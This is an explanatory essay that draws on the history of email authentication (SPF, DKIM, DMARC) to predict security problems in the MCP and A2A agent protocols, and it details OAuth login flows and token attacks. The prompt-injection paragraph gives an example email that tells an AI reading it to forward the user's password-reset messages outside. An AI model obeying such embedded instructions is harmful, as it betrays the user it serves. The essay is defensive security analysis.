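# What email authentication history predicts for security standards in agent protocols

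## Email spoofing, agent protocols and six predictions

Email authentication lets a mail server check whether a message really comes from the internet domain shown as its sender. Engineers designed email in the early 1980s without such checks, and three later standards added them: SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance). These standards made forging a sender's domain harder, but email fraud continued by other means.

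Technology companies are building agent protocols, which are shared formats that AI agents use to reach tools, data and one another. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, sending messages or running code. The people who design and run these protocols face a problem that mail operators know well. When data arrives from a machine that somebody else controls, the receiver must determine who sent it and how far to rely on it. Email provides more than forty years of evidence on how attempts to solve this problem can turn out.

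Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be, while authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do. A party that passes both checks may still intend harm.

### How mail servers came to accept any sender

Mail travels between servers by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) describes a mail transaction in three steps. The sending machine issues a MAIL command with the sender's address, then one or more RCPT commands with the recipients' addresses, then a DATA command followed by the message. The receiving machine answers each command with a numeric code, such as 250 for OK. In Postel's example, Smith at a host called Alpha writes to Jones, Green and Brown at a host called Beta. Beta accepts Jones and Brown but rejects Green with code 550, because Green has no mailbox there.

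Beta could run that test because it had a list of its own users. It had nothing to check Smith against, so it would have replied 250 to any well-formed sender address. The greeting that opens the connection was no stronger. Postel described it as a way to ensure that hosts were talking to the hosts they thought they were, but the calling machine only stated its own name.

The text after DATA begins with header lines such as Date, Subject, To and From. The From line holds a second sender address, which is the one a mail program displays. SMTP handles that line as part of the text, so a forger could put one address in the MAIL command and another in the From line, or the same false address in both.

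All of this was reasonable by the standards of 1982. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* describes a network of military sites, universities and corporate laboratories that was small enough for the participants to recognise each other. Connections were slow and often failed, so designers worried that mail might not arrive.

The weakness remained after those conditions had changed. In *SMTP*, a revision of the protocol, Klensin (2008) still called SMTP mail "inherently insecure" and warned that "even fairly casual users" could make a message appear to come from somewhere else. SPF (April 2006) and DKIM (May 2007) had both appeared by then. Yet Klensin judged efforts to stop users from writing other people's addresses in the sender fields "largely misguided", because honest senders do this too, such as when an assistant writes on a manager's behalf or a sender wants replies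 to go to a different mailbox. Any later check would have to block forgers without blocking these senders, a difficulty that recurs throughout the rest of email's history.

The Council of Europe training text *E-mail spoofing and open SMTP server* defines spoofing as creating messages with a forged sender address. In exact-domain spoofing, the message shows another organisation's real domain, such as a bank's domain on a message the bank never sent.

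Spoofing is often used for phishing, a fraud in which a message imitates something the recipient trusts in order to obtain passwords, account details or money. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current text of that standard, use the word for spoofed messages of this kind. In ordinary use it also covers deceptive messages whose sender address is genuine. The wider sense is more useful here because Herr and Levine state that DMARC can directly combat only exact-domain spoofing.

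### Domain names and digital signatures

The later standards depend on two older technologies. One is the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, where a computer looks up a domain name and gets back a numeric address. The directory also holds short text records, and only whoever controls a domain can publish records under its name. A mail server can look up the domain shown as the sender and read what its owner has published. SPF uses such a record to list the servers allowed to send the domain's mail. DKIM uses one to publish a key for checking signatures. DMARC uses one to tie both results to the visible From domain and to state what the owner wants done with mail that fails.

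The other piece is the digital signature. A signer holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to compute a short string, which travels with the message. Anyone can then run the message, the string and the public key through a calculation that succeeds only if the matching private key produced the string and nobody has altered the signed text since. According to American River College's course text *Spoofing/Authentication*, this shows that the message came from someone with access to the private key. The check therefore can't distinguish the key's owner from a thief who has copied it.

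A signature also means little unless its public key is tied to a name, which in email is done through the DNS. But the DNS shows only who controls a domain, not whether the owner is the company a reader has in mind. Archebelle-Smith writes in *Email authentication*, for the mail provider Fastmail, "Authentication confirms domain identity, not intent." Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker may choose a lookalike domain, such as one that differs from a bank's by a single letter. Because the attacker owns that domain, they can publish correct records for it, and their mail will pass every check.

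### MCP, A2A and prompt injection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched it on 25 November 2024. Until then, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). MCP replaces those connections with a single format. A server is a program that offers data or actions, and a client is the AI application that connects to it. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for systems including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. When a user asks an assistant for the latest version of a contract, the application calls the Drive server, which returns the file's text for the model to read.

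The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and hand it a task, even if different companies built them. Google launched it on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner firms. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a client agent that formulates a task and a remote agent that acts on it. The client chooses a remote agent by reading its Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. In the paper's recruitment example, a manager asks one agent for candidates, that agent passes the search to specialised agents, and another agent later helps with background checks. This sequence is a delegation chain, in which a task passes from a user through several agents along with some of the user's authority.

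In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP, announced that A2A would join it too (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation said that over 150 organisations backed A2A. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other candidate protocols, including one, new that summer, for finding agents and tools, and quotes an industry analyst who calls the situation a "land grab".

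Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as a single sequence of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the material. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the user's password-reset messages to an outside address. The user sees an ordinary email, but the assistant may follow the instruction as though the user had typed it. The same text could appear in a web page, a shared document or another agent's reply. The attacker does not need to forge a sender, just as in phishing from a genuine account.

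### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1982 | Postel publishes SMTP |
| April 2006 | SPF appears |
| May 2007 | DKIM appears |
| 2012 | A group of mail and internet companies makes DMARC public |
| March 2015 | DMARC appears as an informational document, without the status of a standard |
| Early 2024 | Google and Yahoo begin to require DMARC from bulk senders |
| November 2024 | Anthropic launches MCP |
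| April 2025 | Google launches A2A |
| March 2026 | The A2A project releases version 1.0 |
| May 2026 | DMARC joins the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises most internet protocols |

Agent protocols have developed much faster than email authentication did. Mail servers ran SMTP for almost 24 years before SPF appeared. DMARC then spent eleven years as what *DMARCbis, RFC 9989 and the DNS Tree Walk* calls, formally speaking, "a suggestion". Eleven months after its announcement, A2A had a version that Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes as stable and ready for production. The two histories also overlap. Google and Yahoo introduced their rules in the year that Anthropic launched MCP, and the IETF finished its DMARC text two months after A2A 1.0. The designers of agent protocols therefore had nearly all of email's experience to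 learn from.

### Six predictions from email

If agent protocols follow email's course, six things should happen. The list is an inference from the email record as a whole, and no single study proposes it. Each prediction is followed by the reason for expecting it and, where one is easy to name, an observation that would count against it.

1. Optional authentication is adopted late and set up weakly. An organisation that configures authentication bears the work and the risk of blocking its own traffic, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Operators of agent servers face a similar bargain, so many should run with no login at all or with a faulty one. Widespread and sound authentication on public servers, reached without compulsion, would count against this.

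2. Gatekeepers, more than specifications, close the gap. A gatekeeper is a firm or body large enough to make others adopt a rule by refusing those who do not. In Archebelle-Smith's account, the Google and Yahoo rules of 2024 turned authentication from something senders could put off into a condition of reaching inboxes. For agents the gatekeeper might be a maker of popular AI applications, a cloud company or the operator of a catalogue of servers. Adoption should then jump when such a firm begins to refuse connections, and hardly move when a new version of a specification comes out.

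3. Layered checks leave holes between layers. Email has two sender addresses, and a check on one says nothing about the other. Relaying adds a further gap. Klensin observed that login between mail servers generally authenticates one server to the next and leaves the chain as a whole unchecked. Delegation among agents has the same shape. Every agent in a chain may correctly identify its neighbour while nobody confirms that the last action is one the user approved.

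4. Attackers who cannot forge a name register a similar one or use a real account. Herr and Levine place visually similar domain names outside what DMARC addresses, and a stolen mailbox sends mail that passes because it is that domain's mail. The agent versions would be a tool server named almost like a well-known one, and a stolen login for a genuine one. This prediction would fail if attackers kept to plain impersonation even where authentication blocked it.

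5. Authenticated parties still deliver hostile content. A DMARC pass confirms that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name and, as Herr and Levine warn, does not guarantee that delivering the message would be safe. Agents should meet this problem in a sharper form, because an honest server often passes on text that strangers wrote. A company's genuine support-desk server will return a customer's complaint word for word, including any prompt injection inside it.

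6. Compulsory checks concentrate power. Whoever can refuse traffic can also set the terms for everyone who wants to send it. Klensin upheld a mail server's right to turn mail away for any operational or technical reason, and cautioned in the same passage that excessive use of the right would threaten the reach that makes email valuable. If a few firms decide which agents and servers may connect, smaller operators should find themselves following rules they had no part in writing.

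Some of these depend on choices that companies have not yet made. If every major AI application had refused unauthenticated servers from its first day, late adoption would not have occurred. But similar names and hostile content would remain even if every agent and server authenticated perfectly.

### What one precedent can support

Email's history supports a forecast about agent protocols when the cause of the earlier outcome is also present in the new case. Lookalike domains work because a domain check compares a message with a registered name, not with the name the reader thinks they see. An agent protocol that identifies servers by name and lets anyone register a name has the same weakness, so email's history is evidence about it. The argument that adoption will be late is weaker because it depends on costs and incentives, which may differ between a mail administrator in 2010 and a software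 company selling agents in 2026.

Email is also a single case. Its authentication checks came late for general reasons, such as the difficulty of changing a system that everybody already uses, and perhaps for accidental ones, such as the habits of the small community that built it. We can't separate the two from one case. MCP had also been in use for two years by late 2026, so anyone who writes such predictions now already knows something about how its security has developed. The predictions are therefore best read as claims to test against evidence rather than as forecasts made in advance.

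Agent protocols differ from email in ways that both reduce and increase the risk. Anyone who knows an email address can send mail to it, whereas an MCP client connects to servers that a user or developer has chosen, so an attacker must either get a malicious server chosen or insert text into a source that has already been chosen. Authentication also came earlier. Surapaneni and colleagues listed support for it among A2A's design principles at launch, while email went decades without it. For agents, "late" authentication would therefore mean late use of a feature that the specification already offers. But an agent with the right permissions can act on malicious text at once, whereas a person who falls for a phishing message usually still has to do something.

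The speed of adoption may matter most. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of over 70,000 possible MCP servers about 15 months after launch, whereas the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Fast growth could lock in weak security practices before anyone corrects them. It could equally prompt the gatekeepers to act sooner, because a handful of companies already supply most of the models and applications. Email's history is a much better guide to the order of events than to the time between them.

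## What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove about a message

Several of the six predictions depend on what an authentication check does and does not establish. Email's specifications define this fairly precisely, and the checks establish less than the word "authenticated" suggests.

### Three domains in one message

An email can carry three different domain names. The envelope domain comes from the address in the SMTP MAIL command. Receiving servers send notices of failed delivery to that address. The signing domain is named in a DKIM signature. The visible From domain comes from the address in the From line.

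The domains in a message's envelope, DKIM signature and From line often differ for honest reasons. Suppose Acme, which owns acme.example, hires a newsletter firm that owns mailer.example. The firm might write news@acme.example in the From line, sign with mailer.example, and use bounces.mailer.example in the envelope so that it can process failed deliveries itself. SPF checks the envelope domain and DKIM checks the signing domain, but only DMARC compares those domains with the From domain.

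### SPF checks the sending machine

SPF relies on the IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. A forger can type any name into an email, but the receiving server gets the IP address from the connection itself. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Kitterman, 2014), the current text of the standard, states that the risk of a false IP address is nil on a modern, correctly configured system.

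Acme's SPF record might read:

```
acme.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:helpdesk.example -all"
```

When a machine connects and gives an acme.example address in the MAIL command, the receiving server fetches this record and reads it from left to right, stopping at the first match. The term `ip4:192.0.2.10` matches Acme's own mail server and produces a pass. The term `include:helpdesk.example` covers an outside support service that sends mail under Acme's name. The receiver runs the same check on that service's record, and the term matches only if that check passes. The term `-all` matches every other machine, and its minus sign makes the result a fail. An owner who is less sure of the list can write `~all`, which produces a "softfail", meaning the machine is probably not authorised.

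An SPF record may contain at most ten terms that need further DNS lookups, and a receiver that exceeds the limit must return an error. The limit stops attackers from publishing records that make mail servers send many unwanted queries to a victim. It also means that an organisation with many outside mail services can break its own record by adding one more.

An SPF pass proves that the owner of the envelope domain authorised the connecting machine to send mail for that domain. It doesn't identify who wrote the message, because many people may share that machine, and it doesn't cover the From line. Kitterman describes an attacker who puts their own domain in the envelope, legitimately passes SPF, and shows the reader a different name, so that the reader is "lulled into a false sense of security".

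Owners also publish SPF records that authorize too many IP addresses. Herr and Levine blame receivers' historically lax enforcement for the many records that cover very large network ranges. In Acme's case, another customer of helpdesk.example could put an acme.example address in the envelope and pass SPF, unless the service prevents it.

### DKIM checks the signed text

DKIM attaches a digital signature to the message itself, so it does not matter which machine delivers it. The signing server first computes a hash of the body, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the text. It then hashes the header lines it has chosen to protect, together with the signature line that contains the body hash, and signs the result with the domain's private key:

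```
body hash  = hash(body)
data hash  = hash(chosen headers, signature line including body hash)
signature  = sign(private key, data hash)
```

While computing the second hash, the server leaves the space for the signature itself empty. The finished line travels with the other headers:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=acme.example; s=2026a;
  c=relaxed/relaxed; h=from:to:subject:date;
  bh=(body hash); b=(signature)
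```

The receiver combines the selector `s=2026a` with the signing domain `d=acme.example` and looks up `2026a._domainkey.acme.example` in the DNS, where Acme publishes the public key. It then recomputes both hashes from the received message and verifies the signature. Selectors let a domain have several keys at once, so Acme can introduce a new key while mail signed with the old one is still in transit, or give an advertising firm its own key and withdraw it when the contract ends.

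Mail systems often make small changes to messages, such as rewrapping a long header. DKIM therefore offers a "relaxed" way of preparing the text, which ignores common changes in spacing, and a "simple" way, which tolerates almost no changes. This setting is unrelated to relaxed alignment in DMARC.

A valid DKIM signature ties the signed text to whoever holds the signing domain's private key. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) does not offer DKIM as strong proof of who wrote a message or what it contains, and it doesn't require the signing domain to match any address in the headers. An attacker can therefore put a valid signature from their own domain on a message that shows Acme's address.

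The signature also leaves out the envelope, which makes replay possible. A spammer can send one message through a reputable mailbox provider, which signs it, and then resend the signed copy to a huge number of people, and every copy will verify. Another weakness is an optional setting that lets the signer cover only the first part of the body, so that a mailing list can add a footer without breaking the signature. Crocker and colleagues warn that an attacker can use this setting to append text that the reader sees instead of the original.

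### DMARC ties the checks to the visible sender

DMARC starts from the From domain because that is the identifier people use to judge where a message came from, and the only one that every valid message must contain. Its rule is:

```
DMARC passes if
   (SPF passes  AND the envelope domain aligns with the From domain)
OR (DKIM passes AND the signing domain aligns with the From domain)
```

The rule applies only if the owner has published a DMARC record covering the From domain. Without one, a receiver has no DMARC result to act on.

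The domain owner chooses between two forms of alignment. Strict alignment requires identical domains, while relaxed alignment requires only the same organisational domain, which is roughly the name an organisation registered. For example, bounces.acme.example aligns with acme.example under the relaxed form. Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners find the relaxed form sufficient.

Acme's newsletter passes SPF for bounces.mailer.example and DKIM for mailer.example, but it fails DMARC because neither domain falls under acme.example. Acme can fix this by giving the mailing firm either a DKIM key for acme.example or an envelope address under bounces.acme.example with a matching SPF record. A forger can't use either method as long as Acme controls its own DNS.

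Under relaxed alignment, an attacker who gains control of the SPF record for one neglected subdomain, such as old-project.acme.example, can use that subdomain in the envelope, write billing@acme.example in the From line, and pass DMARC. Strict alignment prevents this, but it also breaks legitimate mail that relies on a subdomain match.

The DMARC record also contains the domain owner's policy for mail that fails. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" marks the mail as suspicious, and "reject" treats the failure as a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid. Quarantine and reject count as enforcement. The record can also request summary reports from receivers, which usually matter most at the start. All but the simplest organisations have forgotten a server or an outside contractor that sends mail for them, and the reports let them find these senders before a strict policy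 blocks their mail. Herr and Levine warn that this stage may take many months.

### Four invoices from Acme

The example records below illustrate the limits. Acme publishes the first three, and an attacker who has registered the lookalike domain acme-billing.example publishes the other three.

```
acme.example.
  TXT "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:helpdesk.example -all"
2026a._domainkey.acme.example.
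  TXT "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(Acme's public key)"
_dmarc.acme.example.
  TXT "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@acme.example"

acme-billing.example.
  TXT "v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.7 -all"
k1._domainkey.acme-billing.example.
  TXT "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(attacker's public key)"
_dmarc.acme-billing.example.
  TXT "v=DMARC1; p=reject"
```

A customer then receives four messages, each with an invoice and bank details.

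| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | What the checks prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice from acme.example | Pass, aligned | Pass, aligned | Pass | Acme authorised the sending machine, and somebody with access to Acme's key signed this text |
| Forged invoice showing acme.example | Fail | No signature | Fail | Nothing ties the message to Acme |
| Invoice from the attacker's acme-billing.example | Pass, aligned | Pass, aligned | Pass | The owner of acme-billing.example authorised the use of that name |
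| Invoice from a hijacked acme.example account | Pass, aligned | Pass, aligned | Pass | Exactly what they prove about the genuine invoice |

The forger sends from 203.0.113.50, which Acme's SPF record does not list. If they put their own domain in the envelope, SPF would pass, but that domain would not align with acme.example. A DKIM signature from their own domain would not align either. Acme's DMARC policy requests rejection, and a receiver that honours it will keep the message from the customer. The failure proves only that neither check connected the message to Acme, and a real invoice can fail in the same way after somebody forwards it.

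The lookalike message passes because the attacker owns acme-billing.example. Acme's reject policy doesn't apply because the receiver looks up the policy of the domain in the From line, which is acme-billing.example.

In the hijacking case, the attacker steals an employee's password and logs in to Acme's mail system. Acme's server then sends the message from 192.0.2.10 and signs it with Acme's key, so a receiver that checks only SPF, DKIM and DMARC can't distinguish it from the genuine invoice. Acme's login check failed to stop the attacker, and the customer's mail server isn't involved in that check.

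The three passes are still useful to the receiver because a pass lets a mail provider build a reputation for a domain without worrying that forgers are contributing to it. A filter may distrust acme-billing.example because the name is new, but the hijacked account benefits from the good record Acme has earned over the years.

### How forwarding breaks authentication

Legitimate mail doesn't always go straight from sender to recipient. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer who uses an address at a former university, which forwards all mail to the customer's real mailbox. The university's server makes the final delivery, and the bank's SPF record doesn't list that server. SPF fails if the university keeps the bank's envelope address. If the university substitutes its own address, SPF can pass, but for a domain that does not align. The DKIM signature usually survives because the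 text is unchanged, so the message still passes DMARC. For this reason, the standard forbids domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone.

Mailing lists cause more trouble. When an Acme engineer posts to a public list, the list server typically sends a new copy to each subscriber with the list's address in the envelope. It may also add a tag to the subject line and a footer to the body. SPF then checks the list's domain instead of Acme's, the changed text breaks Acme's DKIM signature, and the message fails both halves of the DMARC rule. Subscribers' servers that follow Acme's reject policy refuse the message. The list software may treat the refusals as a sign of dead addresses and unsubscribe the recipients, even though Acme chose the policy.

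After Yahoo, AOL and other large consumer mail services adopted reject policies in 2014, mailing list operators worked around them by having their software rewrite the From line. Some lists substitute their own address, while others turn bob@example.com into an address like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain, but the address readers see is no longer the author's, and they must trust the list about who wrote the message.

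The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), published in 2019, was meant to avoid this rewriting. Under ARC, a forwarder records the results of its checks on the incoming message, signs the outgoing version, and adds a second signature covering its record and those of earlier forwarders. If Acme's signature no longer verifies, the final receiver can still read the list server's record that the signature verified before the footer was added.

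A seal shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true. A dishonest forwarder could invent a message from Acme and seal a false claim that it had passed authentication. Receivers must therefore decide which forwarders to believe, and ARC doesn't list the honest ones. Herr and Levine found that after a decade of work, neither ARC nor any other method of leaving the From line unchanged had become widely used.

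The DKIM2 drafts propose a more thorough repair. Each server that handles a message would sign it, along with the envelope sender and recipient for that step. If a spammer re-sent a signed message to new people, receivers could detect it because the signature would cover a different recipient. A mailing list that altered a message would also record how to reverse the change. The receiver could then remove the footer and verify Acme's signature on the original text without having to trust the list. DKIM2 is still a proposal, according to *DMARCbis, RFC 9989 and the DNS Tree Walk*, and has no effect on mail today.

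### What the 2026 standard changed and kept

RFC 9989, the IETF's May 2026 DMARC specification, keeps the pass rule and the three policies unchanged. Its largest technical change is in how a receiver finds the organisational domain. This is difficult because mail.acme.example and acme.example belong together, while two companies with names under .co.uk do not. The 2015 text suggested using a public list of shared endings such as .co.uk, but didn't specify which list to use or how often to refresh it, so two receivers could reach different answers.

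Under the new method, the DNS Tree Walk, the receiver looks for DMARC records at successively shorter names. For a message from a.mail.acme.example it would query:

```
_dmarc.a.mail.acme.example
_dmarc.mail.acme.example
_dmarc.acme.example
_dmarc.example
```

The organisational domain is the shortest name with a valid DMARC record, unless a flag in a record identifies it earlier. The receiver makes no more than eight queries, so an attacker can't overload it by inventing names with hundreds of parts. Some receivers still use the old method, so results may differ between receivers. Domain owners can avoid this by using strict alignment and publishing a record for every domain they send from.

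The new text also removes a setting that let domain owners apply a policy to a chosen percentage of failing mail. Receivers had rarely applied it accurately except at 0 and 100 per cent, so a test switch replaces it. The text adds a setting from an earlier experimental extension that lets owners state a policy for subdomains that do not exist. Acme could use it against a forger who sends mail from an invented subdomain such as payments.acme.example.

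SPF stayed in DMARC after the working group discussed dropping it and could not agree. Herr and Levine instead suggest that domain owners put a question mark before any doubtful source in their SPF records. A message from that source then gets a neutral SPF result, so it can pass DMARC only through DKIM.

The standard advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish a "reject" policy. An owner who still wants to should first spend at least a month at "none" and an equally long period at "quarantine", compare the effects, and then tell users that their participation in lists may suffer. The standard first says that receivers "SHOULD NOT" reject a message solely because of the sender's policy, then strengthens this to "MUST NOT" in a later passage. A receiver with no other information to judge by must treat the failing message as if the policy were "quarantine".

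Under this advice, Acme's policy is a mistake if its engineers post to mailing lists. Acme could instead set acme.example to quarantine and send invoices from billing.acme.example, a subdomain with no personal mailboxes and its own reject policy. Registering a separate domain for billing would be worse, because customers would learn to accept names that closely resemble the attacker's.

Herr and Levine write that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, and that it is "unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". The IETF has thus published a "MUST NOT" that its own editors expect most receivers to ignore. This is at least consistent with the prediction that specifications change practice less than large operators do.

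### What the specifications leave out

The standards document most of their limits. DMARC authenticates only the domain, so it can't confirm that the person named before the @ sign wrote the message. It also does not examine content. Kitterman warns that SPF may pass harmful mail from spammers with disposable domains or from an infected machine inside a trusted organisation. All three mechanisms depend on the DNS, and an attacker who can forge DNS answers can make aligned mail appear unaligned or the reverse.

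Like lookalike domains, attacks on the display name are outside DMARC's scope. That name is the free text that precedes an address in the From line. An attacker with an ordinary mailbox can send this:

```
From: "Acme Billing" <k7731@freemail.example>
```

The message passes DMARC for freemail.example. Many phone mail apps show only "Acme Billing", so the reader may never see the domain that the receiver checked. Herr and Levine call this kind of attack "increasingly common". Attackers can also try to avoid the check by putting more than one domain in the From line. DMARC expects exactly one, so a receiver that lets such a message through without special care may show the reader a forged name that nobody has checked.

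### BIMI puts a logo beside the message

Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) is meant to show readers a logo, which is more recognisable than a domain name. The domain owner first moves its DMARC policy to enforcement, then publishes another DNS record, at a name such as `default._bimi.acme.example`, with the web addresses of its logo and, usually, a certificate. When a message passes DMARC, a mail provider that supports BIMI can fetch the logo and display it beside the message.

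The certificate matters because anyone can copy a logo. Before issuing a verified mark certificate, a certification company checks the applicant's identity and its rights to the logo as a registered trademark. Gmail adds a blue tick for senders that hold one. The owner of acme-billing.example could publish a BIMI record pointing to a copy of Acme's logo, but shouldn't be able to obtain that certificate. Unlike DMARC, the certificate ties a domain to a company, but how far recipients can rely on that depends on the certification company's checks and on whether the mailbox provider insists on seeing a certificate.

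BIMI helps against the lookalike invoice only if the customer notices that the usual logo is missing. It doesn't help against the hijacked account, because that invoice would arrive with Acme's real logo and, in Gmail, the blue tick.

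## What MCP and A2A prove about an agent

MCP and A2A build on two security standards that did not exist when SMTP was written. Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects web traffic, and OAuth lets people give one program limited access to their accounts in another.

TLS encrypts a connection and lets the client check the server's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the server's operator controls a domain name. HTTPS is web traffic sent over TLS. If an agent connects to agents.acme.example and the certificate is valid, it has reached a server set up by somebody who controls that name. The owner of a lookalike domain can also get a valid certificate.

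OAuth lets the server identify whom a client is acting for. Suppose Dana works at Birch, one of Acme's customers, and wants Birch's AI assistant to read invoices held on Acme's server. She logs in at an authorization server, a service that Acme trusts to handle logins, and approves the request. The authorization server gives the assistant an access token, a string that the assistant attaches to its requests. The token may carry scopes, such as permission to read invoices but not to change them. Dana's password never reaches the assistant. But anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, so many of MCP's security rules concern where tokens may be sent and which servers may accept them.

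### How a login works in MCP

Authorization is optional in MCP. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for web servers that use authorization, and a public server that requires no login still complies. A server that runs on the user's computer should ignore these rules and take any credentials from the computer's settings.

Where a server does ask for a login, the July 2026 version works like this:

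```
1. Assistant -> MCP server:            request without a token
2. MCP server -> assistant:            refusal, with the address of its metadata
3. Assistant -> MCP server:            fetches the metadata, which names

an authorization server
4. Assistant -> Dana's browser:        opens that server's login page
5. Dana:                               logs in and approves
6. Authorization server -> assistant:  one-time code, through the browser
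7. Assistant -> authorization server:  the code and a secret
8. Authorization server -> assistant:  access token
9. Assistant -> MCP server:            request with the token
```

The secret in step 7 protects against theft of the code. Before step 4, the assistant generates a random secret and sends only a hash of it with the login request. A malicious program that intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't exchange it for a token, because the program doesn't have the secret. This method is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

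After a successful login, Acme's server has verified that an authorization server it trusts issued the token based on Dana's approval. It can't determine whether a later request came from Dana's instructions or from hostile text that the assistant read in a document.

### How MCP's rules developed

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization rules. Early deployments ran the client and server on the same computer, according to Descope (2025), a company that sells login software. A program that reads Dana's files on her computer already runs under her account and has little need for a separate login. The need arose once companies put MCP servers on the internet, where anyone who knew the address could call them.

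In March 2025, MCP added optional logins based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security fixes. This version largely treated the MCP server and the authorization server as one system. If a client found no information about where to log in, it would try default addresses, such as `/authorize`, on the MCP server's domain.

The June 2025 version separated the two roles. It required every protected server to publish a metadata document naming at least one authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A company could therefore use its existing login system, and clients no longer had to guess where it was.

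The same version tied each token to one server. Suppose Acme's authorization server issues tokens that work on both its calendar server and its payments server. An attacker who takes over the calendar server can collect the tokens assistants send to it and use them to make payments. Under the June rules, the client names the intended server when it requests a token, and each server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. An MCP server also must not pass a client's token to another service. If it needs data from that service, it must get a separate token.

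This protection depends partly on the authorization server. The client must name the intended MCP server even if the authorization server ignores that information. If the authorization server does ignore it, the token may not identify the intended server, and the MCP server has to find another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

### Registering a client by its domain

Before an assistant can use an authorization server, it needs a client ID, which identifies the program asking for access. Ordinary web services often arrange the ID in advance, but an assistant using MCP may discover an MCP server only when a user wants to connect to it. Earlier versions of MCP therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the assistant sends a description of itself and the authorization server replies with an ID. An attacker can also register this way, under any name.

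In November 2025, MCP began recommending Client ID Metadata Documents instead. Birch would publish a file describing its assistant, and the file's web address would serve as the client ID:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://birch.example/assistant.json",
  "client_name": "Birch Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://birch.example/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside it exactly matches the file's address. It also checks that the file lists the address where the server will send the one-time code. An attacker who uses Birch's client ID can't have the code sent to their own website, because they can't change the file on birch.example. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change states the principle as "Trust flows from the client's domain, not prior registration."

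This is close to what DKIM does with a key published in the DNS, and it has similar limits. Anyone can register birch-assistant.example and publish a valid file there. The authorization server shows Dana the `client_name` on the approval page. That field is free text, so an attacker can set it to "Birch Assistant", just as they can put "Acme Billing" in front of an email address.

Desktop applications usually receive the code at a local address such as `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`, which means "this computer". Any program on Dana's computer might listen there while claiming to be Birch's assistant, and the metadata file alone can't prevent this. Authorization servers must therefore show the host name that will receive the code, and should display an extra warning when the only addresses are local. They may also restrict which client domains they accept.

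Dynamic registration also contributed to a weakness in MCP servers that act as go-betweens. Suppose such a server connects assistants to a cloud storage service and always uses the same client ID there. Dana approves the connection once, and the storage service saves her approval. An attacker then registers a client with the go-between and sends Dana a link that starts a new login. Because Dana has already approved the go-between's ID, the storage service skips the approval page and returns a code, which ends up with the attacker.

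Security engineers call the go-between in this attack a confused deputy because the attacker makes it use authority it legitimately holds. MCP now requires these servers to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before starting the other service's login.

### The issuer check of July 2026

The July 2026 revision deals with mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorization server obtains a code issued by an honest one. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that MCP is more exposed to these attacks than ordinary OAuth because a single client connects to many servers, each of which may have a different authorization server that the client discovers only at runtime.

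Suppose Dana's assistant connects to a free weather server whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. When Dana starts to log in, the attacker redirects her browser to Acme's authorization server. She sees Acme's real page and approves. Acme's authorization server sends a code to the assistant, which treats the code as part of the weather login. The assistant therefore sends the code and the PKCE secret to the attacker, who exchanges them at Acme for a token.

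To stop this, the client now records the authorization server's name, called the issuer, before opening the browser. It then compares that name with the issuer named in the response. Here the assistant would have recorded the attacker's server but received a response naming Acme's, so it must discard the code. The names must match character for character, including any slash at the end.

Clients must perform the check, but they don't always have anything to compare, because authorization servers should include their identity in their responses but aren't yet required to.

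| Does the recorded server's metadata promise an issuer name? | Does the response contain one? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues |

The last row leaves the attack possible if Acme's authorization server omits its name. Because the assistant treats the login as one to the weather service, it checks the attacker's metadata, where the attacker has no reason to promise an issuer name. So Acme's customers are protected only if Acme has updated its own system, much as DMARC protects a domain only if its owner publishes a record. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers expect a later version to require the issuer name.

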